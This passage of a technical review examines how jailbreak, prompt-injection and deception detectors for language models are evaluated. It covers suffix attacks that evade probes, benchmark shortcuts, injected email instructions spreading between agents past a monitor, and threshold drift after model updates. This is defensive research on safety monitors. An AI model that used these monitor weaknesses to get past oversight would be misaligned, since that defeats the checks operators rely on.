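These averages count each family equally, regardless of size, and they can still hide a complete failure. The linear probe had the highest average recall in the study but caught none of the suffix attacks on Llama 3. A simple filter that measures how improbable the text is under a language model caught all of them at the same threshold setting, because adversarial suffixes tend to look like gibberish. The filter's average AUROC was only 0.595, so a team that chose its detectors by average AUROC would have discarded it.

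Low recall on suffix attacks can come from poor ranking or from the choice of threshold. On Llama 3, the linear probe and HiddenDetect ranked these attacks poorly, with AUROCs of 0.586 and 0.090, while MTK's low recall came from its threshold. Slightly lowering the threshold can sometimes improve recall on a family that a detector ranks well, but operators need per-family results at the chosen threshold to discover the problem.

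The chat models date from 2023 and 2024, and detectors may behave differently on newer and larger ones. The attacks were all published, and nobody adapted them to evade these detectors. Recall would probably be lower against an attacker who did. But a missed attack doesn't always lead to harm. When the researchers read 40 responses that counted as harmful under a standard benchmark, only 3 contained help that someone could act on. GradSafe and HiddenDetect ran partly in modified versions, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the four detectors.

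### Changing the detector's stored examples

MTK also depends on its own examples, a bank of 1,600 prompts called anchors, half of them benign and half malicious. At each layer of the chat model, it counts how many malicious anchors are closer to the new prompt than the nearest benign ones. An algorithm that detects unusual data then turns the pattern of counts into a score.

Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious anchors with prompts in the form of suffix attacks, none of which appeared in the test. They then reset the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. The table gives average recall over three versions of the bank, so the starting figures differ from those for the single released version above.

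| Chat model | Suffix attacks, before | After | Other eleven families, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

As a control, the researchers swapped in 200 ordinary malicious prompts, which did not raise recall on suffix attacks for any model. The gains on the first three models therefore came from the form of the new anchors. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new anchors also lowered recall on the other families. Recall on those families also fell on Llama 2, but the ordinary prompts lowered it by about as much, so that loss may have little to do with suffixes. On Mistral, the new anchors made everything worse.

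Even random changes to the bank can greatly change the measured results. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the anchors, MTK's recall on suffix attacks against Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. In a broader test, they reran the released evaluation with 50 random seeds. The seed that MTK's developers had published gave the highest average AUROC for three of the chat models and the second highest for Llama 2, so results from that seed show the detector close to its best. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about why the published seed ranked so high.

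### Familiar datasets

The averaging rule for AUROC does not hold when each family comes with its own benign examples. Suppose two datasets are the same size, 80% of the first is harmful and 20% of the second is, and the classifier scores every example in the first above every example in the second because of its format. Within each dataset, its scores are random. In 64% of harmful-benign pairs, the harmful example comes from the first dataset and the benign one from the second, so the ranking is right. In 4%, the reverse holds and the ranking is wrong. In the other 32%, both examples come from the same dataset, and the ranking is right half the time. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.80, although it is 0.50 on each dataset. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) calls this the AUC paradox and reproduces it in simulations.

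A probe can also do well on attack data by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained activation probes on 18 public datasets, several of which contained only attacks or only harmless text. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. The probe for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.5, recall on the held-out datasets that contained only attacks ranged from 43% to 99%. Removing the most obvious shortcuts from a related classifier barely changed its AUROC, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the whole gap.

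PIGuard's results on the three injection benchmarks may have a similar explanation. Liu searched its published training data and found 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, the benchmark where it did best. None contained the attacks in Liu's test, but they came from the same generator and used the same kinds of documents. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in the τ-bench records, though only as short standalone prompts. Having seen an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard when the surrounding text was new. It caught 52.1% of the records with one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the records with one of the other nine.

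The choice of benchmark also changed which detector looked best. Across the fifteen detectors, the rank correlation between recall on BIPIA and recall on AgentDojo was 0.01. Between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, it was only 0.28. Prismor's recall fell from 72.2% on AgentDojo to 15.2% on the τ-bench records, while Sheltron's rose from 20.1% to 95.2%. Liu chose where to plant the attacks in τ-bench, and a different place might have favoured other detectors.

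### Prompts written for the test

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a more widely quoted drop. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, many of which present a request as business or research. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

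Accuracy counts benign prompts as well as harmful ones, and about 38% of the public prompts were benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. Young's totals allow only an estimate of recall, because the paper's counts by source don't quite add up and it reports no separate results for the ten benign prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
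| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real, but Llama Guard's recall may not have fallen, even though its accuracy fell by 26 points. Llama Guard labels nearly every prompt safe, so its accuracy roughly equals the share of test prompts that are benign.

The cause of Qwen3Guard's drop is less clear. Young suggests the guards may have trained on the public prompts but says the study cannot prove it. The new prompts were also written to be difficult, and some of the labels are debatable. In one example, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks about the process for accessing the vendor database. Young counts this as an attack, but a guard that sees only the text could reasonably let it through.

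Labels are even harder to establish for deception. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on lies that models were prompted to tell and on lies that the researchers had trained models to tell. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign examples correctly passed, on which guessing scores 0.5. For the detectors that used activations or token probabilities, the median was between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on trained ones.

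A low score on trained lies does not always mean that the detector failed, because a model trained to state a falsehood may have come to believe it and so not be lying. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed anything other than what they said. For their own test, they trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. This makes the labels more reliable but also favours detectors that read the reasoning. The one detector that did so scored 0.82.

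## A fixed threshold on changed traffic or a changed model

A classifier's scores can change after an operator sets its threshold. Users may start sending different kinds of text, or the developer may replace the language model whose activations a probe reads. The same threshold may then flag far more or far fewer benign prompts than the operator intended.

In the equal-spread bell-curve example with an AUROC of 0.95, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and 50% of harmful ones. The table shows both rates at the same threshold after changes to the scores, measured in standard deviations.

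| Change in the scores | AUROC | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1.0% | 50% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.95 | 9.2% | 84% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.95 | 0.04% | 16% |
| Benign scores alone rise by 0.5 | 0.90 | 3.4% | 50% |
| Benign scores alone spread out by a quarter | 0.93 | 3.1% | 50% |

AUROC doesn't change when every score moves by the same amount, but at a fixed threshold, a rise of 1 in every score makes false alarms nine times as common, and a fall of 1 cuts recall from 50% to 16%. Operators are less likely to notice the fall, because complaints about false alarms nearly stop and a missed prompt raises no alert. When only the benign scores change, AUROC drops by 0.05 or less, while the false-positive rate more than triples.

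Repeating the original test may not reveal any of this. If only the traffic has changed, the classifier gives every test prompt the same score as before, so AUROC and recall at 1% FPR don't change. If the model has changed, the test prompts get new scores, but both figures stay the same if every score shifts by the same amount.

Strict thresholds are especially sensitive to shifts in the benign scores. They lie far out in the tail, where examples thin out quickly, so a small shift in the whole distribution multiplies the number of benign examples above the threshold. In the bell-curve model, either of these changes in the benign scores would double the false-positive rate.

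| Intended FPR | Rise in the average score | Increase in the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.36 standard deviations | 28% |
| 1% | 0.27 standard deviations | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.21 standard deviations | 7% |

A 7% increase in the spread of benign scores would lower AUROC only from 0.950 to 0.944. On a test set with 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts, nobody could distinguish that drop from sampling error.

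### From curated instructions to real users

Other jailbreak detectors besides MTK also flagged too many of the real users' prompts in ToxicChat when their thresholds were set on Dolly's curated instructions. Tehabsim and colleagues set every detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, depending on the chat model, the rate was 11.6% to 27.2% for MTK, 12.4% to 19.8% for the linear probe, 7.8% to 30.4% for GradSafe, 12.2% to 17.4% for the filter that looks for improbable text, and 2.6% to 9.8% for HiddenDetect.

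They repeated the check on WildChat, a separate collection of real conversations. The thresholds set on Dolly gave false-positive rates above 5% there in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model. Some prompts that WildChat's automatic labels count as benign may be attacks, but removing those with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference.

These are the results for Llama 2. Recall is the average over the twelve families of jailbreaks.

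| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

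Thresholds set on ToxicChat gave false-positive rates between 4.0% and 6.0% on other ToxicChat prompts, but MTK's recall fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. A developer who calibrated and tested on curated instructions could accurately report 96.5% recall at a false-positive rate of about 5%, but the rate for real users would be nearly five times as high.

With only 200 calibration prompts, some of these rates would exceed 5% by chance, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance would rarely produce a rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that on ToxicChat. The researchers also set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly sample. The false-positive rate stayed lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of calibration prompt mattered more than the number of prompts.

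This is partly because Dolly also supplied 300 of the 800 benign examples that MTK and the linear probe use as reference or training data. The calibration prompts were different, but they came from the same source and tended to score low, which produced a low threshold. GradSafe and the improbable-text filter don't use those examples, yet they also exceeded the target on ToxicChat with all four chat models, so real users' prompts must differ from Dolly's in other ways that affect these detectors' scores.

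Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but still imperfectly. An operator without logs would probably do better to calibrate on another service's real traffic than on clean instructions like Dolly's.

### New wording for the same tasks

A threshold can fail even when the new benign text comes from the same kinds of task. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier for AI agents that exchange emails. Instructions hidden in an email can spread if an agent repeats them in its reply, so DonkeyRail compares the reply with the emails the agent retrieved and raises an alert if the wording is too similar.

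GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol each wrote 192 legitimate replies for calibration and another 192 for testing. Each set was divided equally among tasks that called for an ordinary acknowledgement, a quotation, a paraphrase or reuse of a template. Xiao set each model's threshold just above its fourth-highest calibration score, which allowed at most three false alarms on the calibration set. Neither model had any there, so its four highest scores must have been tied.

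On the test replies, the same thresholds raised 15 false alarms for Luna (7.8%) and 69 for Sol (35.9%). The test used new request templates and new formats for the source emails, and Xiao cannot say which of these caused the increase. In an earlier run, where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the test replies produced no false alarms.

The calibration set's 192 replies also came from only 24 request templates. Having no false alarms in 24 independent units shows only that the true false-alarm rate is below 11.7%, with 95% confidence. Luna's 7.8% is consistent with that limit, but Sol's 35.9% is far above it, so the new templates probably differed from the old ones in a way that affects the score.

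The strict threshold also made the classifier miss almost all successful attacks. Xiao counted an attack as successful if Luna's reply led two further agents to carry out the hidden instruction. DonkeyRail caught 11 of 19 such replies at the default threshold of 0.5, but only one at the calibrated threshold.

These problems did not appear in DonkeyRail's original test, where its AUROC was 0.998 and the default threshold flagged 1.9% of benign examples. The same threshold flagged 36.5% of Luna's replies and 51.0% of Sol's in Xiao's test. Half of Xiao's tasks required the agent to copy text, which is what DonkeyRail detects, so the rate on ordinary email would probably be lower.

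Xiao also found an error in the published results for all 21 versions of the classifier. The developers' code had estimated the rates at the threshold by interpolating between points on the ROC curve, instead of applying the threshold and counting the results. For one version, this gave a false-positive rate of 50% when the actual rate was 1.5%, though the error did not affect AUROC.

### Comparing thresholds across sources

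An evaluator whose benign examples come from several sources can look for transfer problems before deployment. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a developer's report on its own detector, tests the detector on 16 public benchmarks with a single threshold, chosen to keep the overall false-positive rate at or below 1%. For each benchmark, it then finds the threshold that would give the same rate on that benchmark alone. If these thresholds are close together, one threshold can serve all the sources. If they are far apart, the shared threshold will produce a false-positive rate above the target on some sources and below it on others.

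The distance between two thresholds means little unless we know how many benign examples score between them. In another check, Goehausen and Sousa chose thresholds on five random splits of the data and got values from 0.20 to 0.65, which they describe as tight clustering. F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, probably because few examples scored in that range. For another detector, the same range might contain a tenth of all benign prompts. It would be simpler to report each source's false-positive rate at the shared threshold.

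This check also covers only the sources in the test. If they are all curated benchmarks, their thresholds could agree closely and still fail on real users' prompts.

### Probes on an updated model

An update to the main model can change a probe's scores even if the traffic stays the same, because it can change the activations that the probe reads for every prompt. A guard model still gives the same text the same score after the update.

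Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested the same probes on updated versions of those models. Some updates used quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Others were LoRA fine-tunes, which train a small set of added weights and leave the original weights unchanged. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, update, monitoring task, layer and probe training sample.

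Duan judged the probes mainly by AUROC, counting a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update as an operational failure. Quantisation caused a big drop in 1.9% of combinations and no operational failures. LoRA caused a big drop in 43% and an operational failure in 14%. Fine-tuning a quantised model caused a big drop in 54%.

The results also depended on the monitoring task. These are medians over all the updates, except for the last column.

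| Probe detects | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% FPR | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that sound similar | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

The personal-information probes lost the most AUROC, but the high-stakes probes lost the most recall at 1% FPR. The recall figures are rough, because each test set had at most about 150 benign prompts and a 1% rate allows only one false positive. They also apply only if the threshold is reset after each update. Duan does not report how many benign prompts the old threshold would flag.

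### What happened to the old threshold

Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones, and then replaced the language model with a later public version without changing the probe or the threshold. The study covers 18 cases from 16 updates, all of models with at most nine billion parameters. To reduce sampling error, they trained five versions of each probe and repeated the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times.

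The study has two phases of nine cases each. Most cases in the first phase are updates from a base model, which is trained only to continue text, to an instruction-tuned model, which can hold a conversation. Most in the second are updates to models that were already instruction-tuned. For eight of the 18 cases, the table shows the false-positive rate after the update as a multiple of the rate before it.

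| Update | Phase | Change in FPR | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 1 | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 1 | × 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 1 | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1 | × 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first instruction-tuned stage | 2 | × 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
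| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both instruct | 2 | × 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, both instruct | 2 | × 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the largest rise, the false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any case. (The table gives the rise as a factor of 17.4 instead of 15 because it averages the ratios from the separate splits.) The old threshold failed in the opposite direction when Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, flagging about an eighteenth as many benign prompts but catching only half as many harmful ones.

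Altogether, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and at least halved in one. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had gone stale. Shire and Kim chose the twofold limits after seeing the first results, so the count of eleven describes the results but doesn't test a prediction. The largest changes are still well beyond any reasonable limit.

The overall false-positive rate can stay stable while the rate for some users changes. After the Phi update, the probe flagged 1.2 times as many benign prompts overall but 2.2 times as many of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous. A middle-layer probe flagged 5.3% of the XSTest safe prompts before the Mistral base-to-instruct update and 48.0% after it.

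The results were somewhat milder for thresholds set to a 5% false-positive rate, where six cases changed by a factor of two or more instead of eleven. The bell-curve model predicts this direction. But a looser target is not always safer. Shire and Kim also tested whether each threshold's error after the update exceeded the sampling error it already had. It did for two of the seven updates at 1% and for six at 5%.

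### The difference between the two phases

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the first phase, but it changed by a factor of two or more in only three of the nine in the second. Updates to an instruction-tuned model may be less risky, but Shire and Kim changed several other things between the phases that could explain the difference.

In the first phase, both models in each pair read the bare prompt. In the second, the instruction-tuned models read it in their usual chat format, and the probe averaged activations over the user's message only. The second phase also had a larger calibration set. Shire and Kim chose its updates by a rule they had written beforehand, but no such rule exists for the first phase. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

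When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with activations from the last position in the prompt, three cases changed category. In two, the false-positive rate went from normal or raised to less than half the original, and in the OLMo case it moved back within the twofold limits. They also chose new layers for the probes, so the repeat does not isolate the effect of the reading position. In all three cases, the update had also changed the text around the prompt, such as the default system message.

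The second phase is probably closer to what an operator would face, since products usually run instruction-tuned models and replace them with newer ones. Three failures in nine updates would be enough reason to check the threshold with every update. Nine updates are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, and a single case is almost no evidence of how often an update cuts recall.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the Mistral base model themselves. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times the target with general instructions and 21 times the target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Longer training did not make the error worse. Their interpretation is that safety training may move benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run.

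### Shifts and spreads in real scores

The bell-curve example changes the average and the spread of the scores by hand. Shire and Kim tested whether these two quantities also explain what happens in real updates. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same quantities after it. Their two-moment model takes each old score $s$ and moves it to

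$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

It then counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. The moved scores keep the shape of the old distribution, including any unusual tail, and only their position and width change.

In the second phase, they recorded their predictions and then tested the model on 63 combinations of update and layer. It predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of them. Many of these rates had barely changed, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was right in 17, while a version that shifted the scores without changing their spread was right in only 9.

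In the bell-curve example, increasing the benign mean from 0 to 0.5 raises the false-positive rate to 3.4%. If the standard deviation also rises from 1 to 1.2, the rate reaches 6.4%. Adjusting the threshold only for the change in the mean would still leave too many false alarms.

The model calculates the false-positive rate on a set of prompts from those same prompts' new scores, so it explains a change that has already happened and cannot forecast the effect of an update from the old model alone.

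### Checks that need no new labels

An operator who has kept the benign calibration prompts can run them through the updated model and look at the new scores. Shire and Kim built a check from the mean and standard deviation of these scores. It treats both distributions as bell curves and estimates the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one at threshold $T$:

$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\left((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\right)}{1 - \Phi\left((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\right)}$$

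The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example with the larger mean and spread, $G$ is 6.4.

Shire and Kim compared this check with several others on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate on a separate set of benign prompts had at least doubled or halved, as about 103 had. The AUROC rule flags any big drop or operational failure, as Duan defines those terms.

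| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate ($G$) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting flags on the stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The general test, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares the whole distribution of scores before and after the update. It flagged nearly half of the harmless updates, because scores can change in ways that hardly affect the threshold.

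Counting the stored prompts flagged at the old threshold worked about as well as estimating the rate by assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Counting is easier to explain and assumes nothing about the shape of the scores. The bell-curve assumption may have done little harm because the estimate uses all 1,000 stored prompts, while the count depends on the few near the threshold. Neither method was reliable for every model. In the Qwen2.5 case, the estimate missed about two-thirds of the few damaged layers.

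AUROC is still useful after an update, even though the AUROC rule failed almost completely. Duan found many probes whose ranking had deteriorated, and counting false alarms might not reveal that. A probe could still flag 1% of benign prompts while catching far fewer harmful ones. Duan's fine-tunes lowered AUROC by a median of 0.037, compared with 0.009 for Shire and Kim's. The two studies used different models, data and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim could not explain the gap. An operator with labelled harmful prompts should therefore measure recall at the current threshold as well as the false-positive rate.

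### Resetting the threshold

If the check finds a problem, the operator can choose a new threshold from the updated model's scores on the stored benign prompts. In the nine cases of the first phase, this brought the false-positive rate, averaged over many splits, back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. A single reset on 1,000 prompts has the usual sampling error, so an operator with a strict limit would need the more cautious threshold choice that Tong and colleagues describe.

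Resetting the threshold does not always restore the old recall. In the Mistral base-to-instruct case, recall was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% after it at the old threshold, and 35.1% after the threshold was reset. The apparent improvement came from flagging far more prompts of every kind, and the updated model's scores separated the two groups slightly less well at a 1% false-positive rate. In the first-phase cases that involved other models, recall after the reset was close to its original level or above it.

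The operator has to keep the prompts themselves, because the old scores are no use with a new model. The prompts also have to resemble current traffic. A threshold reset on Dolly after an update would still flag too many real users' prompts. Since these prompts alone determine the new threshold, they must come from a source the operator can trust.

Unlabelled live traffic is a less dependable substitute. Shire and Kim tried setting the new threshold to flag the same share of all traffic as the old one. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the additional harmful prompts took up most of the permitted flags and pushed the threshold up. On one of the two datasets, recall fell to between 20% and 23%, and the false-positive rate fell to less than a third of its target.

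Duan proposes a different repair, which leaves the probe and threshold alone and converts the updated model's activations into the form the probe was trained on. To learn the conversion, the operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models. In Duan's tests, the method repaired all 111 probes that needed repair. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of this method, AUROC stayed high, but the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase cases with one version and in six with the other. An operator who repairs the activations may still have to reset the threshold.

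Several systems can also use the same classifier with different thresholds, for example one that blocks text and another that only logs it. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way for all of them to keep their thresholds when a new release of the classifier arrives. Each release comes with a table, fitted to its scores on benign examples, that converts raw scores to a scale based on false-positive rates. A converted score of 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%.

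Berlin, of Cisco AI Defense, tested the method on credit-card fraud. With a table fitted to about 60,000 legitimate transactions, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate flagged 1.02% of about 139,000 others. The raw score needed was 0.02 for a 0.1% rate and 0.9993 for a 0.01% rate, so an operator could have learned little from the raw score about how strict a threshold was. Because the test used one model and a random split of one dataset, it shows that the conversion is accurate on similar data, but not whether it stays accurate after a new model release or a change in traffic.

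Berlin assumes that attacks change quickly while benign traffic stays fairly stable. That may be reasonable for card payments over a few months, but a chatbot's benign traffic can change whenever the product gains a new feature or a new group of users. The operator would then have to refit the table even if the model stayed the same.

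## From error rates to alarms: prevalence, costs and what counts as one case

Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, nearly all flags may be wrong, because precision, the share of flags that are right, also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful.

Suppose a service receives $N$ prompts, a share $\pi$ of them are harmful, and the classifier has recall $t$ at a false-positive rate of $a$. It flags $N\pi t$ harmful prompts and $N(1-\pi)a$ benign ones. Dividing the first number by the total gives

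$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

If 100 of one million prompts are harmful, a classifier with 50% recall at a 1% false-positive rate catches 50 of them and flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 benign prompts, so its precision is 0.5%. On a test set where half the prompts are harmful, the same classifier has a precision of 98%.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Precision | False alarms per harmful prompt caught |
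|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 85% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 34% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 200 |

The formula is easier to reason with when written as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{t}{a}$$

The classifier affects precision only through $t/a$, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, which is 50 here. A flag raises the probability that a prompt is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. Perfect recall at the same false-positive rate would only double the precision, to 1%. For half of the flagged prompts to be harmful at 50% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be 1 in 20,000.

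A stricter threshold raises precision but lowers recall. These results are for two classifiers in the equal-spread bell-curve model, on the same million prompts.

| FPR | False alarms | Caught, AUROC 0.95 | Precision | Caught, AUROC 0.99 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 83 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 22 | 2.2% | 58 | 5.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8 | 7.6% | 33 | 25% |

### Two intrusions a day

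Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records should raise an alarm. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If recall drops to 70% at that false-positive rate, precision falls only from 66% to 58%, so precision depends far more on false alarms than on misses.

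Axelsson also considered the person who reads the alarms. If the detector groups a day's records into 100,000 events and flags one benign event in a thousand, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, alongside at most two real ones. One security officer might manage to check them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to learn to ignore them. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

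One of Axelsson's conclusions, quoted in Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012), is that false alarms should be compared with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not with the number of false alarms that could possibly occur. By that standard, the classifier in the first example raises 200 false alarms for every case it catches, which is much more informative than a 1% false-positive rate.

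### Precision measured on a test set

*Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, shows how test sets differ from real traffic. It cites an earlier comparison on user traffic, in which precision was 77.7% for Bielik Guard, 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 11.4% for a small version of Qwen3Guard. Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of that traffic, so the harmful text it caught made up about 2.2% of the total. By contrast, one of *Baszta*'s own test sets is 43.7% harmful and the other is entirely harmful. On the second, every flag is correct, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The paper concludes that the guards' ranking on one kind of data does not carry over to the other.

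Papers that calculate precision for deployment may still use too high a prevalence. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors that watch AI agents for rogue behaviour. Its best monitor, a language model acting as a judge, has 95.4% recall at a false-positive rate of 5.6%. The paper calculates a precision of 60% "at realistic base rates", but the rate it uses is the test set's 8.1%. If one agent run in a thousand were rogue, the judge's precision would be 1.7%. A second monitor, which matches fixed patterns, has 86% recall but flags 78% of benign runs. At the test set's prevalence, its precision is 8.9%, barely better than the 8.1% expected from flagging runs at random.

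### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it, usually called AUPRC, summarises the curve in one number, as AUROC does for the ROC curve. Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when positive examples, such as harmful ones, are rare.

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, explain why precision-recall curves are useful when benign examples vastly outnumber harmful ones. A large rise in the number of false alarms then barely changes the false-positive rate, so two ROC curves can look alike while their precision differs greatly. In their example, two rankings each contain 20 positive and 2,000 negative examples. The first has an AUROC of 0.813 and an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.514, while the second has an AUROC of 0.875 and an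 AUPRC of 0.038. The first has the higher AUPRC because it places more than half of the positives near the very top.

Davis and Goadrich also prove that ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information. On a fixed dataset, each point on one curve corresponds to a point on the other, except where recall is zero. If one classifier's ROC curve is never below another's, the same holds for their precision-recall curves. Plotting precision against recall only makes some differences easier to see. Joining points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines can be misleading, because precision doesn't change linearly between them. In one of their examples, this gives an area of 0.50, when the correct value is 0.031.

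*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) makes a stronger case for the precision-recall plot. At one operating point in its simulation, a classifier catches 500 of 1,000 positives and flags 160 of 1,000 negatives, so precision is about 75%. With 10,000 negatives, the classifier flags 1,600 of them and precision falls to about 25%, but the ROC curve stays the same. The paper also compares five programs that search for microRNA genes, using a dataset with 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the best AUROC (0.886), but MiRFinder had the best AUPRC (0.106). RNAmicro's AUPRC was 0.054, compared with about 0.008 for random scores.

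McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that rarity makes AUPRC the better measure for comparing models. They write both areas in terms of the false-positive rate at the score of a random harmful example, $S^+$:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - E\left[\text{FPR}(S^+)\right]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,E\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(S^+)}{\text{share of all examples above } S^+}\right]$$

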